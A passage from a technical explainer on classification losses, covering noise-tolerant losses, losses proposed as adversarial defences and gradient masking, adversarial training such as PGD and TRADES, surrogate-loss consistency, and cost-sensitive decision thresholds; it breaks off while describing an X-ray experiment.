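Generative cross-entropy had the highest accuracy in all 12 settings. Its largest lead was on CIFAR-100 with a VGG-19 network and 2,000 training images (20 per class), where its accuracy was 24.4 per cent, against 14.9 for cross-entropy. It also had the lowest ECE in five of the six settings measured. The exception was CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images, where focal loss had a lower ECE but was 1.2 points less accurate.

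The ECE figures are for networks without temperature scaling, which could remove much of the difference between the losses. Roschewitz and colleagues had earlier found that calibration losses did not consistently beat cross-entropy after recalibration. Zhan and colleagues argue that small datasets leave too few labels for a separate calibration set, but choosing one temperature takes far fewer labels than training a network. Focal loss is therefore most clearly useful where recalibration is impossible.

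The choice between cross-entropy and squared error also matters little in recalibration. When Huang and colleagues fitted the same recalibration method with each loss, neither was consistently better across 17 measures of calibration. A new loss they designed for recalibration had a lower average relative error than both on all 17 measures.

The accuracy gain from generative cross-entropy has also not yet been tested on pretrained networks, which developers often use when labels are scarce. Zhan and colleagues name pretraining, text and speech as directions for future work.

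### Training with wrong labels

Mean absolute error tolerates one kind of wrong label exactly. Suppose that a share η of the training labels are wrong, and that each of the K − 1 incorrect classes is equally likely to replace the correct one. The losses 1 − pₖ add up to K − 1 over all classes, whatever the model predicts. If p is the probability of the true class, the expected loss with the noisy label is therefore

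(1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × (1 − p) + η

When the loss is 1 − p, where p is the probability given to the correct class, and 40 per cent of the labels are wrong and spread evenly over the other nine of ten classes, the expected loss is 0.556 × (1 − p) + 0.4. The noise shrinks the loss and adds a constant, so the same classifier minimises the expected loss on clean and noisy labels. This holds as long as fewer than 90 per cent of the labels are wrong. It depends on the loss having a constant sum over the ten possible labels. Cross-entropy doesn't have a constant sum, and a flexible network can lower it by memorising the wrong labels.

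The drawback of mean absolute error is slow training. In a task with 100 classes, an untrained network gives every class a probability of about 0.01. At that probability, the push in the table above is 0.01 for mean absolute error and 0.99 for cross-entropy. In *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, Kurucu, Kumbasar and colleagues (2025) review evidence that mean absolute error can underfit so badly that it does worse than losses with no tolerance to noise. Generalised cross-entropy is a compromise between mean absolute error and cross-entropy, but with softmax it is not convex in the scores, and it can still underfit when there are many classes.

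Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, make the compromise convex by replacing softmax. With β = 1/q, the probability of class k is

pₖ = max(0, (zₖ + φ)/β + 1)^β

where φ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A simple search finds φ for each input, and the loss on an example with label y is −z_y − φ. As β grows without limit, the formula for pₖ approaches softmax and the loss approaches ordinary cross-entropy.

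The loss is convex in the scores for every β from 1 upwards. Training a deep network is still not a convex problem, because the scores depend on the weights in a complicated way, but the convexity may help in practice. On the first 50 classes of WebVision, a set of web photographs with real labelling mistakes, the new version was clearly more accurate than ordinary generalised cross-entropy when both used a β of 1.4.

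Bondugula and colleagues also tested the losses on standard datasets after replacing labels at random. They corrupted the validation labels too, so they could not use clean labels to choose β. The mean absolute error in this table is also a convex version.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.8% | 77.3% | 64.7% | 42.3% |
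| Mean absolute error | 89.3% | 82.6% | 62.2% | 42.0% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 90.6% | 83.8% | 64.8% | 51.4% |
| Minimax version | 91.0% | 83.5% | 64.4% | 52.7% |

With clean labels, cross-entropy and both generalised versions are within half a point of each other. When 40 per cent of the labels are wrong, the generalised versions lead cross-entropy by about six points on CIFAR-10 and nine or ten on CIFAR-100. These gains are large compared with the variation between runs, and the mathematics predicts them. The remaining doubt is how well random replacement represents real mistakes. People mislabel a wolf as a husky more often than as a lorry, and the proof above does not cover errors that favour particular classes.

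The paper also gives an upper bound on the error rate. Training minimises the worst expected loss over a set of distributions whose feature averages lie within a tolerance of those in the training data. If the true distribution is in this set, the minimised worst-case loss is an upper bound on the error rate of a classifier that draws its answer at random from its predicted probabilities. A classifier that instead always picks the most probable class under the same probabilities errs at most twice as often.

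The setting that controls the tolerance must be at least 1.36 to guarantee a 95 per cent probability that the set contains the true distribution. The experiments used 0.00001, which a search had found to work well, so the guarantee does not apply to the reported networks.

Noise tolerance also changes what the probabilities mean. If 60 per cent of one kind of email is labelled spam, the ideal classifier under generalised cross-entropy with β = 1.4 gives a spam probability of 0.81. That is an error if such emails really are spam only 60 per cent of the time, but it helps if the other 40 per cent are mislabelled. In a ten-class task where 40 per cent of the labels are wrong at random, the ideal classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.6 under cross-entropy and 0.999 under the generalised version.

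Calibration on clean test labels partly fits this pattern. After training with 40 per cent wrong labels, the calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 25.3 per cent for cross-entropy and 12.2 per cent for the minimax version. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy did better, with an error of 6.1 per cent against 23.5 per cent for the minimax version. Its overconfidence from memorising may have cancelled its underconfidence from noisy labels there.

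The paper calls its measure static calibration error, which is usually averaged over all classes and so cannot exceed 20 per cent with ten classes. The paper reports values up to 79 per cent on ten-class tasks, so it must use a different scale, and only the ranking of the methods is informative.

All these losses must be set to suit the share of wrong labels, which developers rarely know. Kurucu and colleagues propose learning the setting during training. They add mean absolute error to a modified cross-entropy, (−log p)^(1−μ) / Γ(2 − μ), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The modified cross-entropy is ordinary cross-entropy at μ = 0 and a constant at μ = 1, where only mean absolute error affects the weights. Gradient descent adjusts μ together with the weights. A larger μ reduces the penalty on examples with low p but increases it on those with high p, so a dataset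 with more wrong labels leads to a larger μ.

### Losses presented as defences

Several papers claim that a new loss also protects against adversarial examples. One of them is reverse cross-entropy, by Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*. They train the network to give the correct class y the lowest probability and to spread the rest evenly over the K − 1 others, by minimising

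−(1/(K − 1)) Σ log pⱼ, with the sum over all j ≠ y.

After training they reverse the sign of every logit, so the correct class comes out highest and the incorrect ones have nearly equal probabilities. (Work on wrong labels uses the same name for −Σ pₖ log yₖ, with a finite constant in place of log 0. That loss is just a multiple of mean absolute error.)

Pang and colleagues combine the loss with a detector that rejects an input if its last-layer features are too far from those of training images in the predicted class. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. A 32-layer ResNet misclassified 7.02 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images with the new loss and 7.13 per cent with cross-entropy.

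Pang and colleagues also ran an attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector. On CIFAR-10, the detector scored 12 per cent of the resulting images as more unusual than a typical training image, compared with none for the cross-entropy network. The attack succeeded on the other 88 per cent, but it needed larger changes, with a root-mean-square size of 3.89 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel value, up from 1.26 for the cross-entropy network. Pang and colleagues describe the changes as visible noise, but 3.89 steps is only about 1.5 per cent of the brightness range.

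Guided complement entropy has a similar aim. Chen, Liang and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, present it as a defence that costs nothing extra in training. Write H for the entropy of the probabilities of the incorrect classes, after rescaling them to add up to 1. The loss is

−p^α × H / log(K − 1)

The loss is lowest when the correct class has a probability p near 1 and the other classes share the rest equally. The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which contradicts the paper's explanation. The factor p^α, with α = 1/3 in the main tests, keeps the incentive to equalize the other classes weak until the model gets an example right.

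The paper's results on CIFAR-10 show how much the apparent robustness depends on the attack. Every attack except the last could change each pixel value by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Accuracy with cross-entropy | Accuracy with guided complement entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 14.8% | 41.2% |
| Ten steps | 0.3% | 19.6% |
| 40 steps with momentum | 0.0% | 15.4% |
| 40 steps from a random start (PGD) | 0.0% | 5.9% |
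| Carlini–Wagner, no fixed limit | 0.0% | 0.8% |

An attacker can choose the strongest method, so the relevant accuracy at 0.04 is at most 5.9 per cent. On MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack failed on a quarter of the digits. Without a limit on the change, an attacker could turn any digit into another, so a successful change should always exist. The attack therefore failed because its search didn't find one, and these failures aren't evidence of a large robustness margin.

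Chen and colleagues also used their loss within adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked images. Accuracy under PGD rose only from 41.50 to 41.57 per cent, so almost all the robustness came from training on attacked images.

### How a loss can mislead an attack

A loss can make attacks fail without increasing the robustness margin. If the loss rewards very large scores, the computer may round the probability of the correct class to exactly 1, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow, as described earlier for linear classifiers. An attacker can avoid this by following the gradient of the score margin, which is computed without softmax.

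Large gradients can also be misleading. Suppose the correct class always has a score of 1, and each of nine rivals has a score equal to its own entry of the input, currently 0. Raising a single entry by 1 creates a tie, so the Euclidean robustness margin is 1. But the rivals have equal probabilities, so following the cross-entropy gradient raises all nine entries equally. This attack reaches a tie only when every entry equals 1, at a distance of 3. A test that used it with changes up to a length of 2 would find no adversarial example, although an attack aimed at one rival would succeed at a distance of 1.

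Reverse cross-entropy and guided complement entropy both equalise the probabilities of the incorrect classes, so some of their apparent robustness may come from ties between these classes hindering attacks. Small differences between the classes usually break the tie during a long attack, which is one reason to use many steps and to target each incorrect class in turn.

*Beyond cross-entropy* (Ali, Migliorati and colleagues, 2020) proposes another loss, which keeps the outputs for different classes far apart. It pulls the scores for each class towards a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 70 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the class centres are 99 apart. A network trained from scratch with this loss reached 96.2 per cent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, against 95.8 for cross-entropy.

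Ali and colleagues argue that the separation forces an attacker to make much larger changes to the input. But the separation is a distance between outputs, and scaling up the outputs would increase it without changing any robustness margin. The separation also weakens a naive attack. With scores of 70 and 0, softmax gives each other class a probability of about 4 × 10⁻³¹, so the gradient of cross-entropy nearly vanishes. Distinguishing this effect from real robustness requires an attack that works directly on the scores.

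### Attacks adapted to the defence

Researchers call this problem gradient masking. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) summarises three causes that Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner identified in 2018. Gradients can be missing or wrong because of non-differentiable steps or rounding, depend on randomness at test time, or be too small or too large to use. Losses that produce extreme scores affect gradients mainly in the third way.

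Some simple checks can reveal gradient masking. More attack steps should never make an attack less successful, and attacks that use gradients should beat those that do not. Passing these checks does not prove that a network is robust. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) notes that the usual checks do not cover every possible sign of masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds that most checks give a yes-or-no answer, although networks can mask their gradients to different degrees.

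An adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence, is a stronger test. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) recommends reporting how much effort such an attack takes. Changing the attack's loss function is often a good start. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) tested its own defence and found that cross-entropy attacks were generally weaker than attacks based on the score margin, and that the adaptive versions of both were much stronger than standard PGD.

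Many published defences have failed such tests. Athalye and his co-authors examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their adapted attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two co-authors broke 13 more, even though most of the original papers had included their own adaptive attacks. One of the 13 was a later loss function from Pang and others that replaced softmax cross-entropy and pulled the features of each class towards a fixed centre.

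## Training against worst-case inputs

In the tests of guided complement entropy, almost all the robustness came from adversarial training, not from the new loss. Adversarial training usually keeps cross-entropy but computes it on altered inputs.

### The largest loss within an allowed distance

Ordinary training minimises the average loss at the training inputs. Adversarial training minimises the average of the largest loss that an attacker could cause near each of them:

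minimise over w: (1/n) Σᵢ max L(w, x′, yᵢ), with the maximum over all x′ within a distance ε of xᵢ

Here w stands for the weights and L for cross-entropy. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, credit the method to Aleksander Madry and his co-authors, who published it in 2017, and call it the workhorse for building robust deep networks. One round of training has four steps:

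1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. Start from a random point within ε of each input and take several steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) to raise the cross-entropy.
3. Compute the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the weights at the altered inputs, keeping the original labels.
4. Update the weights and go on to the next batch.

The worst change to a linear classifier's input has a formula, so no search is needed. In the earlier example with 10,000 weights of size 0.01, an input had a score of 2, and changing every entry by 0.04 lowered the score by 4. The ordinary loss is 0.127 and the worst-case loss is 2.127. Doubling all the weights lowers the ordinary loss to 0.018 but raises the worst-case loss to 4.018. Scaling up the weights therefore reduces the worst-case loss on an example only if its robustness margin already exceeds ε.

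In a deep network, PGD may miss the worst input, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum. Training can therefore lower the measured loss by making the search fail, which is one more reason to test the finished network with attacks adapted to it.

### Accuracy and stability as separate terms

An attacker can succeed on two kinds of input: those that the classifier already gets wrong, and those that it gets right but whose robustness margin is at most ε. Hongyang Zhang and co-authors built a loss around this division in 2019 and named the method TRADES. With p(x) for the list of class probabilities at x, the loss on an example is

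−log p_y(x) + β max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)), with the maximum over all x′ within ε of x

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The cross-entropy term rewards accuracy on the unaltered input. The divergence term rewards probabilities that stay the same nearby, whatever the label is.

Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and the worst permitted change lowers it to 0.6. Adversarial training assigns this example a loss of −log 0.6, or 0.51. The TRADES loss is 0.105 + 0.226β, which is 0.33 for β = 1 and 1.46 for β = 6. If the network instead gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 for the original input and every permitted change to it, the divergence is zero and the TRADES loss is just the cross-entropy term, 2.30, whatever the value of β. A large β can therefore make a network more stable but less accurate.

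### The error rate under attack

The adversarial zero-one loss is 1 if the classifier misclassifies at least one input within ε of x, and 0 otherwise. Its average is the adversarial error rate, and one minus that average is the robust accuracy. Mao and colleagues (2023) note that minimising this loss directly is NP-hard for most hypothesis sets. Worst-case cross-entropy therefore serves as a surrogate.

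As with ordinary inputs, the adversarial error rate is at most the true worst-case cross-entropy divided by 0.693. When that loss can approach zero, minimising it also drives the adversarial error rate towards zero.

The guarantee for the excess error does not carry over to worst-case inputs. Suppose there is a positive example at 0 and a negative one at 1.5, and the attacker can move either by up to 1. The positive example can reach every point from −1 to 1, and the negative one every point from 0.5 to 2.5. Any label the classifier gives between 0.5 and 1 is wrong for one of the two, so the adversarial error rate is at least 50 per cent. A boundary just above 1 achieves that minimum, because the attacker can then flip only the negative example. With a boundary at 0.75, the attacker can flip both, and the error rate is 100 per cent.

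These two classifiers have nearly the same cross-entropy if their scores are close to zero in the overlap. The table shows the case where the scores have magnitude 0.001 there and are confident and correct elsewhere.

| Boundary | Ordinary errors | Worst-case cross-entropy | Adversarial error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 of 2 | 0.6936 | 100% |
| just above 1 | 0 of 2 | 0.6931 | 50% |

The lowest possible worst-case cross-entropy is log 2, or 0.6931. As the scores in the overlap shrink towards zero, the classifier with its boundary at 0.75 approaches this minimum, but its adversarial error rate stays at 100 per cent. Worst-case cross-entropy is therefore not consistent for the adversarial zero-one loss.

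### Why convex losses fail

In *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) trace the failure to convexity. They consider an input whose two labels are equally likely. If a classifier gives this input a score of α in favour of the positive class, the expected loss is ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α), where φ is the loss as a function of the score margin. When φ is convex, this average is never below φ(0), so a score of zero is always among the best choices.

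When both classes are equally likely, scores near zero do no harm without an attacker, because either decision is wrong half the time. But such scores can be slightly positive at one point and slightly negative at another nearby. When this happens, an attacker can always find a wrong decision, whereas a classifier that chooses the same class throughout the neighbourhood would be wrong only half the time. The overlap in the two-example case creates the same conflict, even though both labels are certain.

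Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, had reached a similar conclusion for linear classifiers. They fix the length of the weight vector at 1 and leave out the offset, so the score equals the distance to the boundary. An attacker who can move an input by a Euclidean distance γ succeeds whenever the score margin is at most γ. On ambiguous inputs, a convex loss favours scores near zero, where the attacker succeeds.

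They illustrate this with a plot of the best linear classifier under the hinge loss, which is convex, and under a ramp loss. The ramp loss falls in a straight line between two flat sections, and is shifted so that it keeps falling at larger margins. With the hinge loss, 10.4 per cent of the points lie within 0.1 of the boundary, compared with 1.2 per cent with the ramp loss. The ramp classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs but fewer under attack. The comparison uses a single artificial data set and omits cross-entropy, although the theorem covers it.

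Bao and his co-authors later replaced the whole paper with a corrigendum. The original defined calibration incorrectly. In this theory, calibration is a version of consistency checked at one input at a time, unrelated to stated confidence. The original also claimed that calibration always implies consistency, which Pranjal Awasthi and others disproved with a counterexample. The two-example case shows how the claim can fail, because each label is certain, so cross-entropy passes the test at each input separately, but the neighbourhoods overlap. The negative result on convex losses did not change in the corrigendum, but some permitted settings for the other losses did.

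Meunier and colleagues also object that the earlier papers count a score of exactly zero as an error for both labels. Under that rule, an input with two equally likely labels makes every convex loss inconsistent even without an attacker, so the rule alone produces part of the negative result. They assign zero to the positive class instead and still find that no convex loss is consistent with an attacker present.

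### When consistency returns

Minimizing worst-case cross-entropy is guaranteed to minimize the adversarial error rate if some classifier can make that error rate zero. In that case the neighbourhoods of the two classes do not conflict, so the loss can approach zero. The adversarial error rate then approaches zero too, because it is at most a constant multiple of the loss. Meunier and colleagues prove the guarantee under this condition for every loss that is consistent in the ordinary sense, so an attacker can break it only when neighbourhoods conflict.

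Bao and colleagues show in the corrigendum that convex losses can have the pointwise property under the weaker condition that the probability of the positive class stays at least a fixed distance from one half at every input. Suppose the more probable class always has a probability of 0.9. The lowest expected cross-entropy at an input is then 0.325, but a score that changes sign nearby has a worst-case loss of at least 0.693, so a loss close to the minimum rules out such a change. As the overlap example shows, this does not guarantee consistency over a whole distribution.

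Another solution is to change the loss. Meunier and colleagues prove the pointwise property for a family that includes the shifted sigmoid,

φ(α) = 1 / (1 + e^(α−τ)), with τ > 0

At τ = 0, this loss is mean absolute error for two classes. An ambiguous input then has an expected loss of one half at every score, so the loss does not reward a clear decision. At τ = 1, the expected loss is 0.731 at a score of zero but 0.508 at a score of 5 in favour of either class, so the loss rewards a clear decision across the whole neighbourhood. The proof does not establish full consistency for this family, only that approaching the lowest loss also minimises the error under one fixed optimal attack.

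Like mean absolute error, the shifted sigmoid loss is hard to train with because its gradient is small on badly misclassified examples. At a score margin of −5, its gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.002, compared with 0.993 for cross-entropy. A developer who replaces cross-entropy with the shifted sigmoid gives up a strong gradient on these examples in return for a better guarantee on ambiguous ones.

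### A smoother surrogate

Mao and colleagues start from a loss that makes a similar correction. For each incorrect class, they define a ramp that equals 1 when the correct class does not lead in score and falls to 0 once its lead reaches a chosen margin ρ. They sum the ramps, compute log(1 + sum), and take the largest value over all inputs within ε of the original. For an ambiguous two-class input, the expected loss is 0.693 if the score changes sign within that distance, but 0.347 if it favors one class by more than ρ throughout.

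When the minimizability gaps are zero, the excess adversarial error rate is at most a constant times the excess of this loss. The paper gives the constant as log 2, about 0.69, but it must be the reciprocal, about 1.44, because the excess error is 1 and the excess loss is 0.69 when the attacker can flip the decision on an isolated input whose label is certain.

Because the ramp is awkward to optimise, they derive an upper bound that is easier to minimise. With ρ = 1 and cross-entropy as the starting point, it is

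−log p_y(x) + ν max ‖Δ(x′) − Δ(x)‖

where Δ(x) lists the lead of the correct logit over each rival and the maximum again covers the permitted changes. Like TRADES, it combines ordinary cross-entropy with a term for stability, but it measures stability in score differences instead of probabilities.

They compared it with published TRADES results, using the same networks and training procedure and no extra data. Each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, or eight brightness steps. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks.

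| Dataset and network | TRADES: clean | TRADES: robust | New loss: clean | New loss: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 84.33% | 55.19% | 84.50% | 55.79% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 85.21% | 56.70% | 85.59% | 57.41% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 85.34% | 57.05% | 86.16% | 57.77% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.56% | 29.93% | 63.10% | 31.05% |
| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | 93.03% | 57.84% | 93.98% | 58.13% |

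WRN stands for wide residual network, and the two numbers give its depth and width. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. The gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 are between 0.6 and 0.7 percentage points, which is larger than the variation between runs but small compared with the 42 per cent of images on which the best network still fails.

The theory does not fully account for these gains. The upper bound requires ν to be at least √(K − 1) for K classes, which is 3 for CIFAR-10, but the experiments used ν = 1. The guarantee also compares the smoother loss with the lowest value of the ramp loss rather than with its own lowest value, so even a classifier that minimises the smoother loss perfectly may have a high adversarial error rate. The experiments in the main table used a relative of cross-entropy as the starting loss, but Mao and colleagues report similar results with cross-entropy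 itself.

### Lower bounds for several classes

A high worst-case loss may come from poor training or from classes that no classifier can separate under attack. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) computes the unavoidable part of this loss for a given set of examples. The method covers several losses, including cross-entropy, and places no restriction on the classifier.

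For cross-entropy and a fixed allowed distance, give each example i a number ψᵢ, the probability that the classifier can guarantee to its correct class under every permitted attack. If an attacker can move examples of different classes to one common point, their numbers can add up to at most 1, because the class probabilities at that point add up to 1. The lowest achievable worst-case cross-entropy is the smallest value of

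−(1/n) Σᵢ log ψᵢ

under all such limits. In the two-example case, the best choice is one half for each, which gives 0.693 again. Three examples from three classes that can all reach one point get a third each, and the loss is at least log 3, or 1.099.

Minimising cross-entropy and minimising errors can lead to different classifiers when some examples have more conflicts than others. Suppose a positive example overlaps with two negative ones, which overlap with nothing else. A classifier that minimises errors misclassifies the positive example and gets both negative ones right, for an error rate of 1/3. Minimising cross-entropy instead guarantees the correct class a probability of 1/3 on the positive example and 2/3 on each negative one, for an average loss of 0.637. Earlier methods could compute only the minimum error rate, here 0.333, which is also a lower bound on the cross-entropy, but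 a weak one.

García Trillos and García Trillos tested the method on 60 artificial points in three classes and on 200 handwritten digits, 50 each of 1, 4, 7 and 9. The bounds rose with the permitted change, and the cross-entropy bound was higher than the error bound. For the digits, they considered conflicts among at most three classes at a time, which keeps the bounds valid but may make them too low. The solver failed to finish for cross-entropy when each pixel could change by a large amount.

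These experiments are far smaller than those on CIFAR-10. The bounds also apply only to the chosen examples, not to new ones from the same source. If the neighbourhoods of training examples from different classes don't overlap, the bound is zero, but the trained network may still be fragile.

### Measured robustness

The public leaderboard *RobustBench* tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, and by 2021 it listed evaluations of more than 120 models. AutoAttack almost always measured lower robustness than the original papers reported. The organisers also invite adaptive attacks so that developers do not tune defences to a single test. The usual CIFAR-10 setting allows each pixel value to change by up to 8/255.

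In this setting, a 2019 model that also learned from unlabelled images has a robust accuracy of 59.53 per cent, according to RobustBench's software page. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a secondary list with only three entries, gives 66.1 per cent for a model from 2021 and 70.7 and 71.1 per cent for two from 2023. The 2023 models improve on the 2019 model by more than ten points, though the list is too short to establish a record.

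Tsilivis and colleagues nevertheless say that progress on these benchmarks is stagnant and that recent gains depend mainly on extreme amounts of synthetic data. In the 2023 comparison, the gains from changing the loss were all about one point or less, which is consistent with that view.

Searching for worst-case inputs also makes training take much more computation. The networks in the comparison with TRADES were trained for 400 epochs with ten PGD steps per update. Each update therefore needed about eleven gradient computations instead of one, so the 400 epochs took roughly as much computation as 4,400 ordinary ones.

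Their robustness does not seem to come from masked gradients. The largest TRADES network classified 57.90 per cent of the images correctly under 40 steps of PGD and 57.05 per cent under AutoAttack.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The largest TRADES network misclassifies 14.7 per cent of them, and an attacker can make it misclassify another 28.3 per cent. Ordinary networks in the earlier experiments misclassified only 4 to 5 per cent of unaltered images, although the networks differ in more than their training. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when an attacker can reverse the most predictive features. Suppose many faint patterns together identify the class 95 per cent of the time but can be reversed by an attacker, while a robust feature identifies it 85 per cent of the time. Relying on the patterns gives 95 per cent clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, while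 relying on the robust feature gives 85 per cent for both. It is unclear how much of the loss on CIFAR-10 has this cause, and the smoother surrogate raised both clean and robust accuracy.

### A robust fit that does not carry over to new images

Adversarially trained networks often resist attacks on their training images much better than attacks on new ones. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that robust test error typically falls and then rises while robust training error continues to fall. They attribute part of this gap to the implicit bias of gradient descent.

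For linear classifiers, the harm from an attack on every input entry depends on the sum of the absolute weights, whereas gradient descent favours weights with a small Euclidean length. In the standard bound on the gap between training and test error, the term for the attack therefore grows with the square root of the number of entries when training limits the Euclidean length, but not when it limits the sum of the absolute weights.

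If the true rule depends on a few input entries, limiting the sum of the absolute weights should help more as the attack grows stronger. If the rule uses almost all entries but each input has only a few nonzero ones, limiting the Euclidean norm of the weights gives the better bound, even under attack. In simulations on artificial data, Tsilivis and colleagues found that gradient descent and coordinate descent generalised about equally well without an attacker. Under attack, gradient descent did worse than coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time and favours a small sum. In deep networks, the choice of algorithm also mattered more as the permitted changes to the inputs grew.

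### Changes outside the allowed set

Adversarial training prepares a network for the changes its developer chose to allow. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image may change by up to 8/255. Changing all of them by that amount moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. Changing just three numbers from 0 to 1 moves it almost as far, 1.73, but is not allowed because each of the three changes by 255/255. The training loss contains no term for such changes. *RobustBench* therefore ranks models separately for limits on the largest change, limits on the Euclidean distance and common image corruptions. Allowing larger changes does not solve the problem in general, because it can make a network ignore changes that alter the true class.

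Even within the allowed set, a classifier that survives one attack may fail against another. Certified methods instead try to prove that no permitted change can flip the decision. For a linear classifier, the formula for the robustness margin is enough to prove this. For deep networks, Bao and colleagues cite methods that minimise a convex upper bound on the worst-case cross-entropy, whereas PGD gives a lower bound. If the upper bound on an example is below 0.693, no permitted change can produce a wrong decision. The bound may be loose, so failure to certify an input does not show that a successful attack exists. According to its documentation, RobustBench accepts certified models, but its leaderboard focuses mostly on defences that improve measured robustness.

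## Error costs, thresholds and tests for a classifier in use

Adversarial training changes the inputs on which a developer computes the loss, but the loss still treats every kind of mistake as equally serious. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class, whether that class is "tumour" or "healthy". Users for whom some mistakes are worse than others can account for this after training, by changing the probability threshold at which they act, or during training, by giving some examples more weight in the loss.

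### The probability at which to act

Suppose that a false alarm costs 1 unit, a missed case costs 99, and correct decisions cost nothing. For a patient who has the disease with probability p, treatment has an expected cost of 1 − p and no treatment has an expected cost of 99p. Treatment is the cheaper choice when 99p ≥ 1 − p, that is, when p is at least 0.01. For any two costs,

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

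A patient with p = 0.03 is 97 per cent likely to be healthy, but leaving this patient untreated costs 2.97 units on average, compared with 0.97 for treatment. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a rule for any number of classes, which is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost under the predicted probabilities.

The ratio of costs is often uncertain. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a missed case of syphilis is 10 to 100 times as costly as an unnecessary treatment. The threshold could therefore lie between 0.0099 and 0.091. If its classifier outputs good probabilities, a clinic can revise the ratio and move the threshold without retraining.

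Costs can also vary from case to case. In an example of Elkan's, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment, because the refusal may prevent further fraud, and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount x, and approving a legitimate one earns 2 per cent of x. The bank should then refuse when the probability of fraud is at least

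(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

The threshold is 0.40 for a payment of $10, 0.15 for $100 and 0.04 for $1,000. No single pair of class weights in training could produce all three.

People also make mistakes when writing down the costs. A well-known set of German loan data comes with a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer, 5 for lending to a bad one, and zero for the two correct decisions. Elkan objects that a refused loan produces the same cash flow whoever the customer is, so refusing a good customer must have the same cost as refusing a bad one. The mistake doesn't change the threshold, which is a default probability of one sixth, because the decision depends only on the difference between refusing and lending for each type of customer. But it distorts comparisons between groups of customers. For example, a bank that makes each of the four possible decisions once ends up 8 units worse off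 than if it had lent to four good customers, but the published costs give a difference of only 6.

Low thresholds require accurate probabilities near zero, where large relative errors barely change the usual calibration measure, expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease and a classifier gives every patient a probability of 0.001. Its confidence in "healthy" is 0.999 and its accuracy is 0.98, so its ECE is only 0.019. With the 99-to-1 costs, the clinic would treat nobody, which costs 1,980 units. With the correct probability of 0.02, it would treat everybody, which costs 980.

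### Weighting the loss

The other method multiplies the loss on each example by a weight for its class. If an input is positive with true probability q, and the weights are w₁ for positive and w₀ for negative examples, the expected loss of predicting p is

−w₁ q log p − w₀ (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Setting the slope with respect to p to zero gives the best prediction:

p = w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q))

With a weight of 99 on the positive class and 1 on the negative class, a true positive-class probability of 0.01 becomes 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.99) = 0.5. Choosing the more probable class after weighted training is then the same as using a threshold of 0.01 after ordinary training.

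| True probability | Best prediction with 99-to-1 weights | Decision by either method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.090 | do not act |
| 0.01 | 0.500 | tie |
| 0.05 | 0.839 | act |
| 0.50 | 0.990 | act |

The weights add log 99, or 4.60, to every input's score. A user can recover the true probabilities by subtracting the same amount. If training finds the ideal function, applying the error costs during training therefore gives the same result as applying them afterwards.

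Changing the number of examples has the same effect. Elkan derives the factor for multiplying the number of negative examples to move the threshold from one value to another. If a classifier has a threshold of 0.5 and a developer wants it to act at a true probability of 0.01, the developer would keep one negative example in 99. Elkan nevertheless recommends training on the data as they are and allowing for costs afterwards. His argument concerns the standard methods of the time. A Bayesian classifier, for example, models each class separately, so changing the mix of classes changes only its estimate of how common they are. The argument doesn't apply to neural networks, because their classes all share the same features.

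### An experiment with X-rays and photographs

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested whether the two methods are equally good when learning is imperfect. They trained some networks on weighted cross-entropy and others on ordinary cross-entropy. For the second group, they then multiplied each predicted probability by the weight of its class and rescaled the results to add up to 1. They compared both groups on weighted cross-entropy over test images, the loss that weighted training is meant to minimise.

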